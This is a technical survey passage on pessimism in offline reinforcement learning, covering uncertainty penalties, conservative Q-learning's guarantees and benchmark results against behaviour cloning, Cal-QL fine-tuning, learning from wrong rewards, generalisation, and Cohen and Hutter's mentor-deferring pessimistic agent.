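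Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use only two value networks, which many algorithms train anyway. They average the two predictions and subtract half the difference, which gives the smaller of the two. During training, they shift the learner's actions slightly towards those with a higher pessimistic estimate. They added this to TD3BC, an offline method that already keeps its policy close to the recorded actions. Over 17 D4RL datasets, the average score rose from 50.1 with plain TD3BC to 73.7 with the added pessimism. Most of the gain came from maze tasks on which plain TD3BC scored close to zero.

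On one dataset for HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, the error in the estimated values fell from 132.85 to 17.45, but the score also fell, from 48.3 to 46.4. A learner can become much better at predicting its own return without scoring higher.

Other methods learn a model of how the environment responds to actions and train the policy on imagined runs. The danger is that the policy finds actions that pay well only in the model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual remedy, which replaces the reward r by

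r(s, a) − w × u(s, a)

Here u measures the model's uncertainty and w sets the size of the penalty. MOPO, a method from 2020, trains an ensemble in which each model predicts a bell-shaped distribution over outcomes. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, its u is the size of the largest covariance matrix among these predictions. That quantity can also be large where outcomes are random but well recorded, so the learner is penalized for ordinary chance. Disagreement between the models' average predictions is a closer measure of missing data. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses an ensemble to estimate uncertainty for policies that run on real robots.

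All of these penalties depend on accurate uncertainty estimates, and *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that inaccurate estimates often reduce performance. If all the networks in an ensemble make the same mistake, their predictions are similar, so the penalty is small where it should be large.

### What a larger penalty costs

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) measured how scores change as w increases. Their learner, NEUBAY, trains 100 models of the environment and a policy with a memory, which lets it adapt during a run to whichever model fits what it has observed. NEUBAY normally has no penalty, but for this experiment they subtracted w times the models' disagreement, scaled to average 1 over the dataset, and left the other settings unchanged.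 The table gives average normalised scores. NeoRL is a benchmark with narrower data than D4RL, Adroit involves a simulated robotic hand, and AntMaze involves a four-legged robot in a maze.

| Tasks | w = 0 | w = 0.04 | w = 0.2 | w = 1 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9 datasets) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
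| Adroit (3 datasets) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze (4 datasets) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Compared with the same learner without a penalty, the average score on D4RL locomotion rose by 0.3 points at w = 0.2 but fell by 7.0 at w = 1 and 22.7 at w = 5. The effect varied widely between datasets. On one hopping-robot dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Two other datasets also showed large gains, but each of the three needed a different w. Heavy penalties did the most harm on low-quality data, where they significantly lowered the score on 6 of 8 datasets.

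This comparison somewhat favours the learner without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues had tuned its other settings at w = 0, using returns from the real simulator. That learner also cuts off an imagined run once the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. When Ni and colleagues lowered the cut-off to the 90th percentile of disagreement, which made the imagined runs much shorter, the D4RL locomotion average fell to 22.5, because the learner then relied more on inflated value estimates. The experiment therefore measures how much a penalty lowers the performance of a learner that already has another protection against overestimation.

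It also does not show that pessimistic methods score lower in general. On D4RL locomotion, the best competing pessimistic method averaged 83.6 and NEUBAY averaged 80.1. On the full set of six AntMaze datasets, the best pessimistic method that learned a model scored 64.9 and NEUBAY scored 28.8.

### The minimax objection

Jin and colleagues describe their algorithm as minimax optimal, meaning that no other algorithm has a much better worst case. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) object that rules without pessimism can also be minimax optimal. They consider a single choice among k actions, each with a fixed number of recorded trials. Their rules score an action by its average recorded reward minus c/√n, where n is the number of trials for that action. A rule is pessimistic if c is positive, greedy if c is zero, and optimistic if c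 is negative, because a negative c favours actions with few trials.

They show that the worst-case loss of any rule is at least a constant times 1/√n_min, where n_min is the number of trials of the least-tried action. They also show that every c in a range symmetric around zero achieves this bound, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. When the least-tried action could be either very good or very bad, every rule can go badly wrong. In the running example, an optimistic learner wrongly picks C, but that choice would be right if C were as good as its record.

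This doesn't contradict the theorem of Jin and colleagues, because the two results measure the worst case differently. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of trials of each action and look for the largest loss. Jin and colleagues divide the loss by a measure of how poorly the record covers the best policy, so a large loss counts for less when the best action is rare in the record. The objection is that minimax optimality alone is not a reason to prefer pessimism.

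The rules do perform differently on particular problems. Pessimism works well if at least one good action has many trials. Optimism works well if all the actions worse than some good action have many trials, so none of them looks much better than it really is. Xiao and colleagues confirmed both patterns in simulations with 100 actions. Pessimism performed best when the recorded trials were concentrated on the best or tenth-best action, and optimism performed best when the record had few trials of the best actions and many of the rest.

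The condition for optimism is harder to meet when there are many actions. Suppose that m of the k actions, chosen at random, have unlimited trials and the others have one each. Xiao and colleagues show that the upper bound on the loss is smaller for pessimism than for optimism with probability at least 1 − m!(k − m)!/k!. This formula gives one half for two actions with m = 1, and 99.6 percent for ten actions with m = 5. In their simulations, the actual losses also increasingly favoured pessimism as k grew.

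Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can be close to the best in every problem. They construct two problems that mirror each other, with a different action better in each. A rule that leans towards one action makes fewer mistakes in the problem where that action is better and more in the other. A neutral rule does equally well in both, but in each problem some leaning rule beats it by a factor that grows without limit as the record gets longer. With a long record, however, the factor is a ratio of two very small losses, because the two actions differ by at least 0.5 in average reward and so even the neutral rule seldom errs.

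A designer who cares about average performance over plausible problems has another reason to doubt pessimism. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) argues that picking the highest penalised score is inherently flawed for this purpose, and proposes minimising a bound on the average loss directly. Ni and colleagues give an example with two actions, where the record covers only one, whose true average is 0.5. A learner with a large penalty always takes the recorded action. Their learner without a penalty has 100 choices, and it tries the other action at first and then settles on whichever seems better. It loses slightly if the unrecorded action is worse and gains a lot if it is much better. This requires trying actions after training, which may be unacceptable where one bad trial does serious harm.

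Xiao and colleagues justify pessimism by a different criterion. They divide the loss in each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value when told which action is best. For the pessimistic rule, this ratio never exceeds a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the total number of trials. For the greedy and optimistic rules, there are sequences of records on which the ratio grows beyond any constant multiple of that square root. Those rules can pick a worse action whose few trials went well, even when the best action has many trials. Under this criterion, a given loss counts for less when the best action has few trials, because its value is then hard to estimate. The criterion therefore suits records of competent decisions better than records in which people seldom tried the best action.

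## Conservative Q-learning, its gains and its losses

Conservative Q-learning lowers doubtful Q-values without the action counts that the penalty c/√n requires. Kumar and colleagues add a term to the training objective that pushes down the Q-values of actions the learner might choose and pushes up those of the recorded actions. The upward push is at least as strong as the downward push for common actions and weaker for rare ones.

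### The objective

Ordinary Q-learning fits Q(s, a) to a target y, the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Conservative Q-learning looks for the Q that minimises

α × (E_μ[Q(s, a)] − E_data[Q(s, a)]) + ½ E_data[(Q(s, a) − y)²]

Both averages use recorded states. E_data also uses the recorded actions, while E_μ draws actions from a distribution μ that the designer chooses. The conservatism weight α sets the strength of the penalty, and α = 0 gives ordinary Q-learning.

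For a single choice the minimum has a simple formula. Write b(a) for the share of the record in which action a appears and r̄(a) for its average recorded reward. The terms that involve Q(a) are α(μ(a) − b(a))Q(a) and ½b(a) times the average of (Q(a) − r)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(a) = r̄(a) − α(μ(a)/b(a) − 1)

With a uniform μ, which gives each of the three actions a probability of one third, the running example works out as follows.

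| | α = 0 | α = 0.03 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q(A) | 0.600 | 0.618 | 0.658 |
| Q(B) | 0.700 | 0.668 | 0.592 |
| Q(C) | 0.750 | 0.530 | 0.017 |
| Choice | C | B | A |
| True reward | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The learner picks C when α is below 0.008, B when it is between 0.008 and 0.06, and A when it is higher.

This penalty depends on the proportions in the record, not its length. If the record were ten times as long with the same proportions, c/√n would shrink by about two thirds and the conservative penalty would not change. At α = 0.1 the learner would keep picking A, and losing 0.10, however much data it had. Kumar and colleagues note that the α needed for their guarantees falls as the data grow, so a designer with a long record can use a much smaller α.

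In practice, μ is seldom uniform. The usual version picks the μ that makes the penalty largest, with a bonus for spreading probability over many actions. This makes μ(a) proportional to exp(Q(a)) and turns the downward term into log Σ exp(Q(a)), a smooth approximation of the highest Q-value. The penalty then mainly lowers the Q-values of actions the learner currently overrates. In the example, the rewards are so close together that this μ is nearly uniform, and the chosen action changes when α reaches about 0.0078 and again at about 0.056.

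The method adds about 20 lines of code to a standard algorithm and needs no separate model of the behaviour policy. For robot control, Kumar and colleagues let the algorithm adjust α during training, but they fixed α for Atari games.

### What the theorems guarantee

For an objective that contains only the downward push, Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each estimate is at most the true Q-value, minus a discounted sum of αμ/b along the policy's future path, plus a discounted sum of sampling errors. Those errors shrink as 1/√n. If μ only includes actions from the record, a large enough α outweighs the errors, so no estimate exceeds the true Q-value.

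The upward push gives up this guarantee for individual actions. At α = 0.1, A's estimate is 0.658 and its true value is 0.60. What remains is a guarantee about the policy's average. If μ equals the learned policy π, the average penalty in a state is

α × Σ π(a)(π(a)/b(a) − 1) = α × Σ (π(a) − b(a))²/b(a)

The right-hand side is never negative, and it is zero only if the policy copies the record exactly. With a large enough α, the policy's estimated value is therefore at most its true value. The proof also requires the policy to change slowly during training, so Kumar and colleagues gave the policy a smaller learning rate than the Q-function.

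A guarantee of this kind can lower the learner's performance when the record is short, as it did with c/√n. Reducing C's estimate to its true value of 0.20 takes an α of 0.075 with a uniform μ, but the learner switches from B to A at a smaller α.

Let D be the sum above without the α. A further theorem shows that conservative Q-learning maximises the policy's return in a model built from the record, minus α/(1 − γ) times the average of D over the states that the policy visits in that model. The method therefore penalises leaving the behaviour policy. D is 0.25 for always taking A, 5.25 for always taking B and 24 for always taking C, whereas the KL divergences for the same policies were 0.22, 1.83 and 3.22. D thus increases far more steeply than the KL divergence as actions become rarer. Among these three policies, always taking C has the best penalised score until α reaches about 0.0027,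 then always taking B has the best until α reaches 0.02, and always taking A has the best after that.

The safe-improvement bound uses the behaviour policy as its reference. With high probability, the learned policy's return is at least the behaviour policy's return minus ζ, where

ζ = sampling error − improvement measured in the record

The sampling error grows with D and with the number of actions, and shrinks with the square root of the number of visits to each state. The bound guarantees an improvement only when the measured gain exceeds the sampling error.

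The example shows why that condition matters. If the policy may mix actions, the best penalised policy at α = 0.1 takes A 71 percent of the time, B 22 percent and C 7 percent. It earns 0.632 in the record, compared with 0.622 for the behaviour policy, but its true value is 0.596, compared with 0.600 for the behaviour policy. The apparent gain comes entirely from C's four lucky trials.

### Scores against behaviour cloning

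In 2020, Kumar and colleagues tested conservative Q-learning on D4RL. Over 18 locomotion datasets, it averaged a normalised score of 71.7, compared with 36.6 for behaviour cloning and 6.1 for soft actor-critic, an online method without pessimism. Its capability cost was therefore −35.1 relative to behaviour cloning and −65.6 relative to soft actor-critic. Results varied a great deal across datasets.

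| Dataset | Behaviour cloning | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| hopper-random-expert | 10.1 | 110.5 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 11.3 | 98.7 |
| antmaze-medium-play | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| kitchen-partial | 33.8 | 49.8 |
| hopper-random | 9.8 | 10.8 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 107.0 | 104.8 |
| pen-cloned | 56.9 | 39.2 |

The quality of the data explains much of this pattern. The hopper-random-expert dataset mixes an expert's runs with those of an untrained policy. Cloning imitates both, while a learner that uses the rewards can tell them apart. In the maze, there may be no single recorded run that reaches the goal, so the learner has to join pieces of several. Purely expert data leaves little to improve, so errors in the Q-values can only make the policy worse.

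The pen task, by contrast, involves a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom. The algorithm has to estimate log Σ exp(Q(a)) by sampling actions, and the estimate is noisy in so many dimensions. A variant that avoids part of this noise scored 40.3 on pen-cloned, still well below cloning's score.

The Atari results suggest that pessimism matters most when data are scarce. With 1 percent of a recorded training run, conservative Q-learning scored 14,012 on the game Q\*bert, while the better of two methods without its penalty scored 384. With 10 percent of the run, conservative Q-learning scored slightly lower than one of those methods on two of five games.

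Some of the 2020 margins over cloning have not held up. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh re-ran both methods on 15 locomotion datasets. The table gives averages over three simulated robots. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and "medium-replay" data (called "mixed" in 2020) come from that policy's whole training history.

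| Data | Cloning, 2020 | Conservative Q-learning, 2020 | Cloning, re-run | Conservative Q-learning, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 | 17.7 | 2.4 | 10.2 |
| Medium | 23.9 | 60.5 | 56.1 | 57.8 |
| Medium-replay | 20.5 | 40.5 | 24.8 | 72.0 |
| Medium-expert | 53.0 | 90.7 | 62.7 | 96.4 |
| Expert | 113.9 | 122.9 | 102.1 | 100.4 |

On medium data, cloning's score more than doubled, and the gap between the methods shrank from 36.6 points to 1.7. Differences in implementation, tuning or dataset version could explain the change. Over all 15 datasets, conservative Q-learning still averaged 67.3 against 49.6 for cloning, but 91 percent of that advantage came from the six datasets that mix policies of different quality. Someone whose data come from one steady policy can expect a much smaller gain, which could become a loss if they can test only a few policies, as Kurenkov and Kolesnikov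 found.

### When rewards add something to good demonstrations

A record of competent behaviour looks like the natural case for cloning. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, worked out when a learner that uses rewards can still do better. Let κ be the coverage ratio from the first section, the most that the best policy overuses any state-action pair relative to the record. Let S be the number of states, N the number of recorded steps and H = 1/(1 − γ) the effective length of a run. If no run can earn more than 1 in total, the bounds on suboptimality, leaving out constants and logarithms, are

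- (κ − 1)H/2 + SH/N for cloning
- √(κSH/N) + κSH/N for a conservative learner

More data cannot shrink the first term of cloning's bound, because a clone of imperfect behaviour stays imperfect, but it does shrink the conservative learner's whole bound. If the data come from exactly the best policy, κ is 1 and cloning's bound becomes SH/N, which no offline method can improve on in the worst case. The conservative learner in this proof subtracts a penalty from each reward, like the learners in the previous section, so its bound applies to conservative Q-learning only by analogy.

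Even with near-expert data, learning from rewards can work better than cloning if runs start from different states in deployment, or if only a few states are critical, meaning that only a few actions there are good enough. A robot has many acceptable moves when crossing an open room, but few in a narrow doorway. Rewards let a learner settle on any acceptable move in the open, while a clone uses up data reproducing the demonstrator's exact choices. The proof of this second point covers a method that keeps its policy close to the data, not a pessimistic one.

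In practice the answer turned heavily on tuning. The table gives success rates in percent on expert data.

| Task | Cloning | Conservative Q-learning, untuned | Conservative Q-learning, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 |
| Ant, medium maze, varied starting points | 55.2 | 19.0 | 67.0 |
| Ant, large maze | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robot arm, open and grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 |
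| Robot hand, door | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 |
| Robot hand, pen | 73.0 | 64.0 | 74.1 |

Across all 11 tasks, the untuned version beat cloning on one and the tuned version beat it on eight. Some of those wins are within the noise, since each result comes from only three training runs. The comparison gave cloning an advantage, because its reported score came from its best checkpoint. The experimenters tuned without online trials, using the Q-values as a guide. When the Q-values became extremely negative, they randomly switched off parts of the network during training to limit overfitting. When the Q-values were stable, they used a different adjustment that lets the network fit more detail.

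Conservative Q-learning's largest gains over cloning came when it trained on noisier data. Kumar, Hong and colleagues trained conservative Q-learning on runs by a noisy expert, including failed attempts, and cloning on an equal amount of clean expert data. On the open-and-grasp task, conservative Q-learning succeeded 92.4 percent of the time and cloning 33.2 percent. On a longer task that adds picking and placing an object, the success rates were 85.7 and 14.5 percent. Noisy runs include mistakes and recoveries, and a method that trains on rewards can learn from both. For a team that can collect its own demonstrations cheaply, adding some noise may therefore help more than perfecting the demonstrator.

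### Too much conservatism

The re-run scores also make it possible to estimate how much excessive pessimism lowers performance, because Kim and Oh included several methods that try to reduce it. Mildly conservative Q-learning, from 2022, estimates the behaviour policy and trains the values of unsupported actions towards a value close to that of the best supported action, instead of lowering them without limit. Kim and Oh's own method, CPQL, changes the target y.

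Ordinary targets use one recorded step and then the estimated value of the learned policy's next action. CPQL uses up to five recorded steps and blends the shorter and longer targets. Training then converges on the value of a mixed policy that gives weight m to the behaviour policy and 1 − m to the learned policy. This value depends less on doubtful actions, so a small α is enough to prevent overestimation.

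Kim and Oh bound the suboptimality by the sum of two terms. The first grows with the weight m and with the distance between the best policy and the behaviour policy, while the second grows with α and shrinks as m rises. A large m therefore suits data collected by a good policy. A large α pulls the learned policy towards the behaviour policy, whether or not the behaviour policy is good.

| Average D4RL score | Cloning | Conservative Q-learning | Mildly conservative | CPQL |
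|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (15 datasets) | 49.6 | 67.3 | 79.2 | 83.5 |
| Robotic hand (8) | 11.7 | 11.7 | 15.5 | 20.8 |
| Ant mazes (6) | 20.0 | 50.6 | 46.4 | 66.3 |

Conservative Q-learning scores lower than CPQL, the reference policy, by 16.2 points on locomotion, 9.1 on the robotic hand and 15.7 in the mazes. CPQL scored 70.9 on pen-cloned, so conservative Q-learning's earlier loss to cloning came from the method, not from a lack of information in the data.

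CPQL's inventors ran these comparisons, and even in their results the milder methods do not always score higher. In the large mazes, mildly conservative Q-learning scored 2.5 and 7.5, while the original method scored 15.8 and 14.9. In a small maze with varied data, the original scored 84.0 and CPQL scored 68.6. Kim and Oh also warn that multi-step targets can lower performance on poor data because they follow the bad decisions recorded there. They found CPQL much less sensitive to α than the original, which matters to anyone who cannot tune α in a simulator.

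*Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that methods which train only on recorded actions are too conservative when the record lacks the best ones, as often happens in large or continuous action spaces. It proposes making limited use of the network's guesses about nearby actions and limiting how far those guesses spread through later training targets.

### The drop when online training begins

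Underestimated values cause a separate loss when a developer trains an agent offline and then lets it continue learning online. Suppose heavy conservatism has left B with an estimate of 0.10. Once online, the agent tries C and earns 0.20 on average. C now looks better than B, so the agent abandons a good policy for a bad one until new trials bring B's estimate back to 0.70.

Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, saw this happen in a simulated task where a robot picks up an object and places it in a container. After offline training, the Q-values from conservative Q-learning were far below the true returns. When online training began, the Q-values jumped and the success rate fell. The success rate recovered as the Q-values reached their proper range.

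Their remedy is a one-line change that replaces Q(s, a) in the downward term with the larger of Q(s, a) and V_ref(s), where V_ref is the value of a reference policy, usually the behaviour policy. The downward push on an action's estimate stops once the estimate falls to V_ref. With V_ref at 0.60, B's estimate would stay near 0.60 or above, and a reward of 0.20 from C would not look attractive.

The table gives averages over 11 tasks. Regret is the average shortfall during online training, on a scale from 0 (best possible) to 1 (worst).

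| Method | Score before online training | Score after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| The same, then soft actor-critic | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

Cal-QL's average score before online training was no lower than the original method's, so the correction did not visibly reduce offline performance. The two methods differ most on the pen task, where conservative Q-learning's score fell from 55 to 13 during online training and Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. The second row shows that removing the penalty when online training starts does not solve the problem.

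Nakamoto and colleagues also compared the two methods on narrow and varied maze data. When the data came from a controller that always ran between the same two points, plain conservative Q-learning's performance dropped and never recovered, while Cal-QL improved steadily. On varied data the two performed alike, because conservative Q-learning's value estimates were already high enough. Pessimism therefore causes the most trouble later when the data is narrow, which is also when it seems most necessary offline.

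Cal-QL keeps training on the offline data alongside new experience. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) reports that, without the offline data, Cal-QL's performance also drops at first and then has difficulty exceeding its starting level. Kim and Oh found that a larger α made the drop worse when training switched from conservative Q-learning to soft actor-critic. Agents that started from CPQL's values avoided the drop or recovered quickly. Cal-QL also avoided it in their tests, but improved more slowly.

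### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

The penalty can also protect against errors in the reward. If every recorded reward in the running example is replaced by zero and μ is uniform, the formula gives 0.58α for A, −1.08α for B and −7.33α for C, so the learner picks A for any positive α. It earns 0.60, as much as cloning, without any information about which actions earn reward. It picks A even if every recorded reward has the wrong sign.

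Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found this effect in larger problems. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline methods on D4RL and robot manipulation tasks. Besides the true rewards, they used three wrong ones: zero everywhere, random numbers, and the negated true reward. On several hopping and walking robot datasets, two methods proven to be pessimistic learned good policies from the wrong rewards, and in a few cases better ones than from the true rewards.

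Li and colleagues give a two-part explanation. First, a sufficiently pessimistic learner behaves as if it had a rule never to leave the recorded states and actions during the whole run, not just at the next step, which they call a survival instinct. Second, staying within the record must mean doing well. When the hopping robot falls, its run ends, so long recorded runs are mostly good ones. To stay among recorded states, a learner has to keep the robot upright, which in this record also means moving forward.

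The effect disappeared where the second part was missing. All recorded runs of the HalfCheetah robot have the same length, and agents trained on them with wrong rewards usually did no better than cloning. The medium-replay datasets contain many different ways to stay upright, and agents with wrong rewards generally did worse there than agents with true ones. More varied data can therefore make a learner more dependent on a correct reward.

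Conservative Q-learning benefited less than the other pessimistic methods. With wrong rewards, it failed almost completely on all the walking robot's datasets except the expert data. The reason may be that its penalty doesn't enforce the rule strictly enough, since it applies to the policy's average value and, as the example showed, can raise the estimates of common actions. This explanation is a conjecture, because Li and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

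Given these results, part of a pessimistic method's D4RL score may come from staying close to a favourable dataset rather than from using the rewards. Li and colleagues suggest also training each method on wrong rewards, so that the difference in scores shows what the rewards contributed.

Li and colleagues also tried using the effect for safety. They deleted every unsafe transition from a dataset of robot tasks and trained agents on the rest with two ordinary pessimistic methods. The agents earned about as much reward as those trained with the best specialised safe-learning methods and mostly kept violations low, except on tasks that involve moving in a circle. This protection depends entirely on the data. If the behaviour policy in the example had taken C 80 percent of the time, a learner with zero rewards would pick C. Li and colleagues warn that if the data is biased against the user's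 goal, a learner could fail even with a correct reward.

### New levels and new instructions

The penalty protects against a change in the environment only when the common actions happen to remain good. If B's true reward falls to 0.30, as in the first section, a learner that α has pushed towards A does better than one that picks B. If A's reward falls instead, the same α makes the learner do worse.

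In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) tested how offline learners cope with environments absent from their training data. They used Procgen, a set of 16 video games whose levels are generated by a program. Each learner trained on a million recorded steps of expert play from 200 levels. The researchers used another 50 levels for tuning and 100 for testing. Behaviour cloning clearly outperformed conservative Q-learning and every other offline method tested, on both the training levels and the new ones.

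Cloning still scored highest on new levels when Mediratta and colleagues mixed expert play with play by a policy half as good, although offline RL usually beats cloning on such data. When they trained and tested on a single level instead, offline RL methods matched or beat cloning on most games with the mixed data, in line with D4RL. Cloning's advantage on new levels therefore comes from having many levels and not from a faulty implementation of offline RL.

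With the mixed data, all methods' scores dropped by about the same amount between training levels and new ones, so these results do not show that pessimism makes agents more fragile. Conservative Q-learning scored lower on new levels largely because it had learned less from the training levels. Estimating values across 200 different levels seems to be harder than copying actions across them. The penalty gave no visible protection to make up for the weaker learning.

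A second test used WebShop, a simulated shopping site where an agent must find and buy a product that fits a written description. The learners trained on 452 human demonstrations and were tested on 500 instructions. Cloning again had a higher average score than conservative Q-learning on both training and test instructions, and the highest success rate of the three methods on the test instructions.

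Variety in the data helped far more than quantity. Mediratta and colleagues kept the dataset at a million steps while raising the number of training levels in stages from 200 to 100,000, and scores on new levels rose substantially. Going from one million to ten million steps on the same 200 levels improved scores only slightly. This fits the maze results from 2022, where tuned conservative Q-learning beat cloning by a wider margin when the data had varied starting points. In those experiments, though, the maze stayed the same, so the recorded rewards were still correct.

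Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that in new environments the pattern of pessimism matters more than the amount. They test this with a two-jointed arm that has to bring its hand to the centre of a circle. The shoulder sits at one of four points on the circle, 90 degrees apart, during training, but can sit anywhere on it during testing. Rotating the whole scene does not change which joint movements are best, so a good learner should treat all the positions alike.

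To separate the effect of pessimism from the rest of offline learning, they trained networks to reproduce Q-values they had deliberately set too low. The underestimation was the same at all four positions in one version and differed between positions in the other. The table gives test returns averaged over 50 training runs, where the best possible return is about 1.

| Largest underestimate | Same at every position | Different between positions |
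|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

Underestimates as large as ten times the largest possible return did no harm when they were the same everywhere. Uneven underestimates hurt more as they grew. The largest uneven ones also cut the return on the training positions to 0.51, so not all of the loss at that level is a failure to generalise. Weltevrede and colleagues prove a matching result for infinitely wide networks. If the pessimism respects the symmetry and leaves a wide enough gap between the best action and the others, the policy is optimal in the new environments with high probability, however large the underestimates. They also construct cases where a learner with mild but uneven pessimism does worse than one with extreme but even pessimism.

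Offline learners' penalties are usually uneven because they depend on how often each action appears in the record. Suppose the example has two rooms with identical rewards. The record contains A, B and C in the usual proportions of 80, 16 and 4 percent in the first room, and 56, 40 and 4 percent in the second. At α = 0.1 with a uniform μ, conservative Q-learning picks A in the first room and B in the second. A network trained on both would have to learn to act differently in the two rooms, even though they differ only in how the data was collected.

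One remedy is to enforce the symmetry directly. Weltevrede and colleagues recorded data at a single shoulder position and trained implicit Q-learning, an offline method that avoids evaluating unrecorded actions. Its test return was 0.49 with expert data and 0.32 with poor data. Adding rotated copies raised these to 0.94 and 0.61. An extra training term that makes the policy give the same output for a scene and its rotated copy raised them to 0.98 and 0.85. The researchers report similar results for conservative Q-learning. However, the designer has to know the symmetry beforehand, and the experiments cover only this arm.

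## Agents that plan for the worst case and defer to a mentor

A pessimistic learner with a fixed dataset can't find out whether it has rejected a good action. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that keeps learning while it acts and can hand any decision to a mentor. They designed it for environments where the next observation may depend on the whole history, the same situation may never recur, and some mistakes are permanent. Counting the records for each state doesn't help in such environments, so the agent is instead pessimistic about world-models, which are descriptions of the whole environment.

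### How the agent decides

A world-model assigns a probability to each observation and reward, given the history and the next action. The agent starts with a prior weight on each of a countable set of world-models. After every step, it multiplies each weight by the probability its model assigned to the observation and reward that occurred, then rescales the weights to add up to 1, which gives the posterior weights. The agent keeps similar weights on models of the mentor and updates those weights only when the mentor acts.

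At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It takes world-models in order of posterior weight, heaviest first, until their combined weight exceeds β, the pessimism level.
2. It finds each policy's lowest value in any of those models, and selects the policy whose lowest value is highest. That value is Y.
3. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates X, the value that this mentor would earn in this world.
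4. It draws a random number Z, for instance uniformly between 0 and 2. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

Values here lie between 0 and 1, so a steady reward of 0.70 has a value of 0.70. Suppose five world-models share the posterior weight in the three-action example. Model 5 fits everything that has happened so far but predicts zero reward from now on.

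| World-model | Posterior weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0.3, the agent considers only model 1 and picks C. At 0.5 it adds model 2 and picks B, and at 0.8 it adds model 3 and picks A. At 0.9 it still picks A, but model 4 lowers Y to 0.45. At 0.95 and above, the set includes model 5, so Y is zero and the mentor decides.

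Suppose β = 0.9 and the agent is certain that the mentor always picks B. If the agent draws model 1 or 2, X is 0.70. It then defers if Z is less than 0.25, which has a probability of 0.25/2 = 0.125. Averaged over all the models the agent might draw, the probability of deferring is about 0.09.

### Why the agent needs a mentor

Without a mentor, the same agent would pick A, and the rewards from A would soon rule out models 4 and 5. Models 1, 2 and 3 make the same prediction about A, so further experience with A can't separate them. Model 3 would keep about 18 percent of the weight, enough to stay in the set at β = 0.9. The agent would therefore pick A forever and earn 0.10 less per decision than the best policy, although a few trials of B would settle the question.

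With the mentor available, Y is now 0.60, and X is 0.70 whenever the agent draws model 1 or 2, so it defers on about 4 percent of decisions. Each time, the mentor picks B, and the reward is evidence against model 3. Once model 3's weight falls below 0.10, the agent stops considering it and picks B itself, having learned about B without ever trying C. Y then rises to 0.70, which X can't exceed, so the agent stops deferring.

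### What Cohen and Hutter prove

The proofs assume that the true environment is among the world-models, that the mentor's true policy is among the mentor-models, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, the agent's value in the limit is at least the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. This is because a world-model can keep its weight only if its predictions about the outcomes of the agent's actions converge to the truth. If the mentor kept looking better than the agent's own policy, the agent would keep deferring and would learn from the results what its policy was missing.

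The capability cost relative to the mentor is therefore zero or negative in the long run. Cohen and Hutter give an example where it is negative, in which the mentor flips a fair coin between an action that gives a reward of 1 and an action that gives 0.5, for an average of 0.75. In the long run the agent takes the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β. Cohen and Hutter also expect the agent to outperform human mentors on many real tasks, arguing informally that people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99 percent certain.

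The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E, we can define a twin of the true environment that behaves identically until E occurs and then gives zero reward forever. Until E occurs, the twin predicts as well as the true model, so the ratio of their weights stays at its starting value, c. If the twin is in the set that the agent considers, any plan that immediately causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another plan, or defers to the mentor if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

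The twin drops out only if its weight falls to 1 − β or less. The true model's weight can shrink through bad luck, but the probability that it ever falls to one k-th of its prior weight w is at most 1/k. It follows that

probability that the agent never causes E first ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

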